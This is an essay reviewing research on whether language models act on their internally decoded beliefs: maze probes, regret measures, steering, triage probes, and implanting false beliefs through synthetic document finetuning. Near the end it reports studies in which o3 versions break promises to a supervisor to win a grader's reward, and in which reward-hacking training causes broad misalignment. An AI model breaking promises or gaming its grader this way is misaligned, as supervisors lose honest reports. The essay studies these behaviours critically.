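If the four moves lead to states worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, the model should choose them 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. The value g(s) is a weighted sum of the model's average activations in state s. Fitting adjusts the weights to make the moves the model actually made as probable as possible. It uses no information about where the goal is. If the model usually heads for the key first, cells near the key should have high values in the states where the character doesn't have it yet.

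The method has to assume something about how the model chooses, because behavior alone is not enough to separate values from mistakes. It assumes that the model is more likely to make better moves, with a fixed amount of randomness. If the model had a habit of moving right regardless of what it valued, the method would tend to record this mistake as a preference for cells on the right.

### Splitting regret into two parts

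Regret is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to state 1 and 0.3 to state 2. Action A is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action B is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The agent chooses B.

An agent that knew the state would always get 1, while B has an expected value of 0.3, so the expected regret of choosing B is 0.7. Without knowing the state, the agent's best choice was A, which has an expected value of 0.7. Choosing B instead lost 0.4 in expected value, and this loss is the belief–action gap. The other 0.3 is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent could expect to gain by learning the state before choosing. If the agent had chosen A, its expected regret would have been 0.3 and its gap zero.

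In general, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, let c be the chosen action, and let E be the average over states under the agent's belief:

expected regret = E[max Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, c)]

belief–action gap = max E[Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, c)]

value of perfect information = E[max Q(s, a)] − max E[Q(s, a)]

Each maximum is over the actions. The gap and the value of information always sum to the expected regret, because max E[Q(s, a)] cancels when they are added.

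Okcu and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up position in the maze, where the character might be in any of nine cells. Moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up 3.95, while a character that knew its cell could expect 5.34. If the character moves right, its regret is 2.87, which consists of a gap of 1.48 between the two moves and a value of information of 1.39. Moving up would have avoided about half of this regret, even without the character knowing its cell.

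*STOCKTAKE* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents in long decision tasks, without decoding their internal states. It compares each agent with a reference player that applies Bayes' rule to the same observations the agent received. It rejects comparison with an all-knowing player, because the shortfall would then mix what the agent didn't know with what it knew and didn't act on. The Bayesian comparison is fairer, but an agent that draws poor conclusions from its observations will still fall short, even if it acts perfectly on those conclusions. *STOCKTAKE* therefore also uses the agents' written rationales to estimate when they noticed a problem and whether they then acted on it. The maze study avoids counting poor conclusions as poor choices by calculating the gap under the model's own decoded belief, provided that the probe decodes it correctly.

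### Before and after reasoning

The model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning than before. The table gives averages for all decisions, for those in which every probe's top answer was right both times, and for those in states that the researchers had kept out of the probes' training:

| Decisions | Gap before | Gap after | Value of information before | Value of information after |
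|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| 2,465 with every probe right | 0.514 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.266 |
| 762 in states new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The decoded beliefs seemed to become less accurate after reasoning. In states not used to train the probes, the position probe identified the correct cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Its answer was within one step of the correct cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Accuracy for the key and the door fell from 100% to just under 90%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

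I doubt that the measurements can carry this conclusion.

 

A probe that decodes beliefs as less certain than they are would produce the pattern in the table, a smaller gap with a larger value of information, even if the model had not changed. For the agent that believes 0.7 and 0.3 and chooses the action suited to the less likely state, decoding the belief as 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the measured gap from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the value of information from 0.3 to 0.45.

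The probe may have missed information that was available to the model. The whole grid stays in the prompt, so the model can look up its position when needed, without keeping a copy in the last three tokens of its reasoning. In 15 states, the researchers also asked the model directly which neighboring cells were blocked. Its answers were all correct, while decoding from the activations was 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction. The model could evidently access facts that the probes missed, although it may have worked them out only when asked.

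The doubt remains even for the 2,465 decisions in the row where every probe was right. In new states, the position probe was right after reasoning in only 13.1% of the 762 decisions, or about 100. Nearly all of the 2,465 must therefore come from states that the probes had seen in training, where a right answer is weaker evidence of what the activations represent.

The value model is even weaker. In new states, it predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among four moves would get 25% right, and always predicting the model's most common move would beat 25%. The gap compares each move with the value model's top-ranked move, so a sensible move counts as a misfit whenever the ranking is wrong. A value model that predicts moves better also tends to produce smaller gaps, which could explain part of the fall in the gap.

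As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value model to the planner's best moves, and it predicted them much more accurately than the model's own moves. In a related experiment with a four-room maze, accuracy was 45.4% for the model's own moves and 96.0% for the best ones. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify a good move, at least with training on the right answers, but the model's behavior does not fully reflect that information. This result supports the study's broader claim better than the change in the gap does.

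The clearest mismatches can be seen without a probe or a value model. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall although it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases were chosen from among the failures, so they don't show how common such mismatches are. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) offers some independent evidence about the effect of reasoning, from tasks that all required an outside tool. It takes the share of cases in which a model judged the need for a tool correctly but failed to act, and subtracts the share in which it judged the need wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3 235B that answers directly and 1.96 for a version that reasons first. The reasoning version therefore had little net tendency to judge correctly and then fail to act, though a difference near zero can still hide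 many mismatches in both directions.

### When the choice settles

To find out when the model settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

They define commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move never changes. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. When the text also contained a clear announcement of the move, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Commitment can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its preferred move a probability above 0.9, its preference later changed in 8.9% of cases.

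This timing is also a problem for comparing beliefs before and after reasoning, because the later probes typically read tokens hundreds of positions after the choice had settled. Before the choice settled, 68% of the model's sentences were about reading the grid, compared with 29% afterward. The belief that mattered for the choice may have been much clearer in the middle of the reasoning than at the end.

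In 46 of the decisions, the researchers also asked the model about its surroundings while it reasoned. The six questions covered the four neighboring cells, the key and the door. Accuracy was 82.8% before commitment and 83.0% from then on. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed right. Mistakes about the immediate surroundings therefore explain few of the changes. Mistakes about the route to the key or the goal might explain more, but the questions didn't cover the route.

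In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found early commitment in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from the first part of its reasoning. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model read the reasoning text and name an answer only if the text had indicated one.

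On MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned the model's final answer a probability of over 90% from the beginning.

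On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together. To compare the two sets, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rise in the probe's accuracy and the rise in the text reader's accuracy as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also came after its answer was settled.

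The researchers call reasoning "performative" if it continues without revealing that the model is already confident. Some of this late reasoning may be checking rather than show, as when a careful student who is fairly sure of an answer still reads the other options. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The lost 3% may come from answers that further reasoning would have corrected, or from errors by the probe.

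Signs of doubt in the text (reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking) were also more common when the model really was unsure. They appeared in 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses, compared with 2.0% in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. But these signs did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's answer, and the order varied between models and question sets.

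A multiple-choice answer is both a statement of belief and a choice, so this study cannot show a gap between the two. It does show that probe design matters. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, while the successful probes combined activations from all the tokens so far and learned which to weigh most. The maze study's probes used only three tokens, which is another reason to think they may have missed beliefs stored elsewhere.

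### Redirecting the choice

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that once a model had settled on an answer partway through its reasoning, the remaining steps seemed to have no causal influence on that answer, while the earlier steps showed real uncertainty. This finding concerns steps that the model writes itself, but text that a researcher inserts can still change a choice that looks settled.

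Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that the transplanted reasoning had led to an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the text, and the move originally chosen for the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to have this effect.

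The researchers could also often change the model's move by adding one sentence, which claimed that a second look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

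These experiments show that the choice depends on the written reasoning, but not that the model acted against its beliefs. Reasoning taken from another decision describes a different position in the maze. A model that follows it may have come to believe it is in that position and chosen a move that fits. The added sentence is also a claim about the grid, and a model that believed it would be mistaken about the facts.

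Edits to the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.77 with how decided it actually was, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Copying all the activations of those tokens at one layer produced it in 20.8% of cases.

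The failure of these edits is weak evidence about whether the model uses its beliefs. The probe at this site detected how decided the model was, not where it believed the character was, and none of the edits targeted the decoded position, key or door. The model also still had access to the rest of the reasoning. Finally, the researchers had no edit known to work on this model, which would have shown that their technique could succeed.

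### Beliefs and payoffs in strategic games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu looked for a similar gap in games with hidden information. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose between actions A and B at the same time. The model knows the payoffs and all past moves, but not the probabilities with which its opponent chooses.
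- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one private card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token before the model's move, and also asked the model about the hidden facts. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tests: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the matrix game, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The stated beliefs were more accurate for the secret word, where the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and instead compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words.

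The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because they were trained on many games with known answers while the model answered without such training. The decoded beliefs became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences, and their changes followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on. By round 10 of the matrix game, the correlation between the decoded changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

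To measure how many points each model lost by not using its belief, the researchers calculated what it would have scored in the matrix game by always choosing the best action under its decoded belief. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent plays A. If action A scores 8 points against A and 2 against B, its expected payoff is 6.2. If action B scores 3 against A and 6 against B, its expected payoff is 3.9. A model that plays A 80% of the time has an expected score of 5.74, so it would gain 0.46 points by always playing A.

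Acting on the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. That share doesn't show how large the gains were, because even a model that played the best action 99% of the time would gain a little in every game. But the result was similar when the researchers replaced each model's probabilities with its single most likely action, and the payoff lost by not acting on the belief was large. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play. Acting on its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

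It is less clear how much of this loss comes from neglecting beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of all games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A player in such a game can find the better action by reading the payoffs correctly, without any belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to use the payoffs, and using its belief better would not help.

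Part of the loss comes from Llama's bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best action under the decoded belief, but B's probability was lower and varied widely when B was best. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter and not the position. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced the bias, but neither stating it nor omitting it gave consistently higher payoffs across the games.

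*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another reason why models fail to take actions they can identify as correct. Some situations require random choices, such as occasional bluffing in poker, and language models are poor at choosing at random with the right probabilities. This could matter in poker, but it cannot explain the losses in the matrix game, because always playing the better action against an opponent with a fixed strategy is never worse than mixing the two actions.

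The prompts asked only for an action, so these results describe play without written reasoning. Newer models did better. The researchers could not decode GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs, so they asked for them. Acting on its stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, were mostly free of the letter bias. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, though the result with three actions suggests that the gap between beliefs and choices can return as games become more complicated.

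### Whether decodable information is a belief

Sobotka and colleagues define belief without requiring that the model use it, so that they can measure how well the model uses its beliefs. They rely on accuracy instead because a game, unlike most questions about the world, has a hidden fact that the experimenter knows and that is relevant to the best move.

They use linear probes because each part of a network, like a probe, begins by multiplying activations by fixed weights and adding up the results. The next operation in the network could therefore use whatever a linear probe finds. They still count it as a failure to turn beliefs into actions if the model's choices depend on a less accurate representation, since better information was available.

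However, information can be available to a model without the model believing it. A doctor who makes a decision without opening an envelope that contains a test result is not acting against a belief, even though reading the result could improve the decision. Similarly, the weights that would extract the information may exist only in the probe, which the researchers trained on the right answers. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, such information would not be a belief.

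The objection matters most for the payoff result. As a control, the researchers fitted a linear predictor to the raw record of the game, without the model's activations. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the network had computed something about these that the record did not directly contain. But it predicted the opponent's strategy, the belief behind the 95% figure, almost as well as the probe did. Counting the opponent's past moves gives a good estimate of that strategy. The probe may therefore have computed this estimate from a copy of the record in the activations, and the model may never have formed an estimate to act on.

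Sobotka and colleagues reply that the payoff comparison holds however the probe relates to the model's computation, and that stated beliefs show the same pattern. Both replies are fair. The models did earn fewer points than they could have with the available information, and a model that states a good estimate of its opponent's strategy can evidently produce one. But it may do so only when asked, just as it may notice a wall only when asked about it.

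Good play also did not always require a decodable belief. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers varied what the model had to work out to tell them apart. The opponent's type was hardest to decode when the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, leaving the model to derive the strategies. Yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in this version, more often than in the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have chosen its action directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without representing the opponent's type.

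Steering gave mixed results as well. The researchers added the probe's direction to the model's activations to push it toward a different belief about its opponent, then tested whether its choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. In the matrix game, they did in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near 50%. The decoded direction therefore has some influence on choices in the matrix game, but the models' choices must also depend on information that the probe does not capture.

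## Whether a decoded belief causes the choice

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so a match between a decoded belief and a choice doesn't show that the belief caused the choice. Something that usually accompanies the belief may have caused the choice instead. To find out, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the choice changes with it.

Researchers can test whether a decoded belief causes a choice by deliberately changing the belief, which is called an intervention. Suppose a model orders a test for patients whose risk it puts above 10%, and a probe decodes a risk of 5% for a patient the model does not test. Researchers edit the activations until the probe reads 30%. If the model now orders the test, and a random edit of the same size does not have the same effect, the edited state influences the choice. The random edit is needed because almost any large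 disturbance can flip a decision. Even then, the edit might have pushed the model toward the word "test" without changing its view of the patient. The evidence that the belief caused the choice is stronger if several different outputs change in ways that fit the new belief.

A failed intervention shows much less, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or later layers may undo the edit. The new belief may also be on the same side of the decision threshold as the old one. Raising the decoded risk from 15% to 30% should not affect a model that tests whenever the risk is above 10%, even if the model relies on that belief. A negative result is good evidence only when researchers know that the edit changed the belief enough to matter, and in the maze study they did not know this.

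### A probe that does better than the model's answers

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's internal states to correct its mistakes in triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent action. A physician wrote 200 short cases, 132 of them with a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Another 200 cases were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard.

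Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, read each case and wrote an assessment. A program counted a hazard as detected if the assessment contained a phrase like "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised a false alarm in 40 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe at layer 23 of 28 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

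The researchers then tried four ways of editing a model's internal states. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes information through 33,732 medical concepts that people can read and adjust. For each case, they changed the strength of the 20 concepts most associated with its type of hazard. The best setting switched these concepts off, which is unexpected if the model uses them to represent danger.

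For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of many separate features. Of these features, 3,695 were associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in correctly detected cases, and then to twice that level.

The other two methods added a direction to Qwen's activations at the last token. This direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. The researchers computed it at layer 22, where detected and missed cases differed most in how the model ranked words like "emergency", and at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

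| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random edit of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Hazard features set (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
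| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

Even the best edit left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. It probably did more than a random disturbance would, because at strength 5 the model caught a net 10 more hazards with the layer 23 direction and a net 6 fewer with a random direction.

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen has near-perfect knowledge that current methods cannot reliably turn into action, but these edits were a poor test of whether Qwen uses that knowledge. The directions at layers 22 and 23 separate detected hazards from missed ones, not dangerous cases from safe ones. The layer 23 direction is only moderately similar to the one that separates dangerous from safe cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means identical). The autoencoder edit targeted features associated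 with danger, but no version of it changed any output, so there is no evidence that it could change one. The comparison also covers only hazards. A direction that made the model more likely to flag any case as dangerous would correct some misses but add false alarms in benign cases.

### What the 53-point gap measures

The study's main result is a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's measured knowledge and its actions, calculated by subtracting its detection rate (45.1%) from an AUROC of 98.2%. These numbers are not comparable, because a detection rate depends heavily on the cut-off for raising an alarm and an AUROC doesn't depend on any cut-off. A model that ranked every case perfectly but raised the alarm only for the most dangerous 45% of hazards would have a gap of 55 points, even though all its answers followed from its ranking. A model that raised the alarm in every case would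 have a detection rate of 100% and a negative gap.

Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct in 70%. The probe made 15 errors in total, so it must have detected at least 129 of the 144 hazards (90%).

Part of the remaining difference comes from the program that scored the answers. It recognized "call your doctor" but not advice in the third person, such as telling a coordinator to contact the patient's provider. With a refined program, Qwen's detection rate rose to 72.9%, so at least 40 of the 79 recorded misses were scoring errors. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw does not bias the steering results because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But they computed their directions from the detected and missed groups, so those directions may partly reflect how the advice was phrased. The hazards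 also include 21 privacy problems, for which sensible advice might contain none of the phrases the program looks for.

It is also doubtful that the probe found knowledge in the relevant sense. At layer 0, where the network has done little or no processing, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 95.5%, so the words of the case were almost enough to identify a hazard in this dataset. Some of the signal could also come from the source of the case, since 66% of the physician's cases contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%.

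The probe was also trained on hundreds of labeled cases, while Qwen had only an instruction. As Basu and colleagues suggest, a trained classifier that outperforms the model's answers could be useful as a safety monitor. But its better performance does not show that Qwen believed a patient was in danger and failed to act on that belief.

### A good ranking with a misplaced cut-off

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a simpler task in which the correct answers are certain. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, read premises and a conclusion, then answered YES or NO to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not".

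The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument that were not in its training data, had an AUROC of 0.964. The AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4, so the network seems to have computed much of the signal after that. Some of the signal was only plausibility, because a probe still reached 0.82 when the model's input contained the conclusion without the premises.

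This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge, but most of it was already in the model's output. Let m be the model's score for YES as the next word minus its score for NO. If the software allows only these two answers, then

answer = YES if m > 0, and NO if m < 0

This margin m ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The model still answered YES every time because m was above the cut-off of zero in every trial, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Similarly, an examiner who gave better essays higher marks would still pass every essay if all the marks were between 60 and 80 and the pass mark was 40.

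To correct the problem, Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off. They fitted a new one on 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, holding out each form in turn. The new cut-off, about 2.9, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to almost exactly zero, raised accuracy to about 82%, and left the ranking of the cases largely unchanged.

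The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, about 40 points higher than that of the model's answers, and the new cut-off recovered 31 of those points. The misplaced cut-off therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the apparent hidden knowledge in this model. The probe's advantage was smaller in larger models. Its AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6B model and by only 0.008 in the 8B model. A little information still did not reach the output. In the 82 trials that a 4B model got wrong, a probe gave the right answer 63% of the time.

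The explanation fit a second task less well. In this task, the 0.6B model checked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the output scores contained less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. On longer paths, neither was much better than guessing, and the model had probably not worked out the answer. Moving the cut-off also cannot help if the ranking is backward, as it was for the 4B model on the logic task when arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO and the options came in a particular order.

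A misplaced cut-off can be mistaken for a preference. A model that accepts every conclusion behaves as if rejecting a valid argument were far worse than accepting an invalid one. But such a preference should not disappear after four examples or depend much on how the question is worded. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, Villuri and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from the cut-off, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

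When only two answers are possible, the margin determines the choice by definition, so no intervention is needed to establish that step. The researchers did not edit the state that the probe read at layer 18, so it is unclear whether that state produces the margin. All their tasks were artificial, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

The same fault could explain some of the triage errors. Qwen missed many hazards but raised relatively few false alarms, as it would if its cut-off for raising the alarm were too high. Only strong steering would then change an answer, and the strongest edits did work best. But Basu and colleagues had Qwen write free text and did not measure a yes–no margin. They found that words like "911" ranked very low among Qwen's predictions at the end of the prompt, even for hazards it detected, probably because an assessment rarely begins with such a word.

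### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also intervene by training a model to believe something false, then checking whether its choices change to match. In synthetic document finetuning, they describe a world where a false claim is true and have a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, such as articles and textbook passages. They then train the model under study to predict this text, much as it originally learned from web pages.

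Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, to train Llama 3.3 70B. One of their 24 false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without stating it:

- write the code for a smart oven
- describe the temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery
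- estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment

If a model had only learned to repeat a sentence about cakes, its answers to these questions should not change. The trained models usually answered as if the implanted claim were true, though less reliably for blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Models that only read the false claim in their prompt also acted on it, but they often gave it up when they were instructed to reason from first principles or when a second model argued against it. The trained models mostly kept the claim under the same pressure, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. A model can therefore make choices that fit a claim without believing it, and testing choices alone would have missed this difference between the prompted and trained models.

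Even the trained models' beliefs could depend on the task. One model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same with claims in the prompt, so they did not detect the difference between implanted and prompted claims that arguments revealed. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. Only the most plausible falsehoods escaped detection: all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Detection does not show that the model disbelieved a claim, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does,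 and a probe could pick up traces of that style.

This method needs new training for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model, based on Qwen3 8B, to believe whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the claim and never cited the tag or the prompt as the source.

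For claims absent from training, the belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 in the original model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, these beliefs held up better than those of a model that had only been prompted, but less well than beliefs implanted one at a time.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for disbelief inside the network, using a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words. Words like "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but much less often in the trained model. Further training, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag, raised most belief rates, but they warn that it may only have taught the model not to mention the tag.

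An implanted belief can also fail to influence what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring system to earn reward without doing the task properly. The models' answers about reward hacking then became favorable, but the models still became broadly misaligned when later training taught them to do it. This did not happen when a prompt during that later training presented reward hacking as acceptable.

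### Testing belief and desire in animals

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, whose beliefs they can only infer from behavior. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings it, or it may press out of habit. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire requires experimental evidence for both. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes their criteria: the animal must show that it knows how its behavior is related to the outcome and that it wants the outcome.

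To test for the belief, experimenters break the link between the act and the outcome. The strength of this link, or contingency, is

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose a rat gets food half the time when it presses a lever and never when it doesn't, so ΔP is 0.5. The experimenters then also start giving it food half the time when it doesn't press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but ΔP is now zero because pressing no longer changes the chance of getting food. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the animal typically presses less. A rat that pressed only because food had followed pressing in the past would have less reason to cut back.

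To test for the desire, experimenters make the outcome less valuable. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, then eats pellets until it is full. If it presses the lever because it wants pellets, it should now prefer the chain.

*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* uses a version for people, in which a vending machine gives one snack when tilted left and another when tilted right. The experimenters announce that one snack is now worth fewer credits, then let participants tilt the machine without seeing what comes out. Participants therefore can't learn a new preference by trial and error and have to remember which snack each tilt gives.

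*Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed only if it passes both tests. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that people can know the link between an action and its outcome without changing their behavior. With people, researchers can ask what they believe about the link as well as observe what they do.

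Some behavior looks purposeful but fails the test for being caused by a belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a visual signal predicts food and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Once the pecking died out, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should not have made it start again.

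Heyes and Dickinson accept that an animal can also fail a test because the experimenters changed the wrong thing. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry should change how much they want sugar water, and so how hard they work for it, but this happens only if the rats have previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire. Similarly, when editing a network's activations doesn't change its choice, the edit may have changed the wrong thing.

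### A similar test on language models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose actions because they expect a grader, the automated process that scores their work, to reward them. The experiment resembles the contingency test, but it changes what a model believes will follow from an act, not what actually follows. Asking a model what a grader rewards would not show whether that belief causes its choices, and telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards might make it suspect a test.

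In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers ran this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a capabilities-focused stage of training that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

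Comparing two copies helps remove any effect that both sets of documents share. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because both contain so much about honesty. A comparison with the untrained model would have mixed this shared effect with the effect of the belief about the grader. The documents also changed beliefs about the leadership, but a model that mainly followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. *Social Priors* (2026) adapts the paired design to models' beliefs about their users, to study trust and cooperation.

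To match the animal tests fully, researchers would also have to devalue the grader's reward without changing the model's belief about what earns it. Feeding a rat until it is full does this for food, but nobody knows how to satisfy a language model's desire for reward, if it has one. Researchers could tell the model that the reward now counts for less, as in the vending machine test, but this assumes they know why the model values the reward. The late version of o3 might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Changing its belief about the grader would affect its choice in either case.

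## What it takes to intend an outcome

An agent intends an outcome when it chooses an action because it believes the action will bring about that outcome. The outcome can be a means to a further end, so an agent that wants a grader's approval only to get something else still intends to get the approval. Expecting an outcome is not enough. For example, an AI medical assistant may expect a scan to find a disease, earn the hospital a fee and cause the patient discomfort, but if it orders the scan because of only one of these effects, it intends only that one.

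### Intention and the agent's own beliefs

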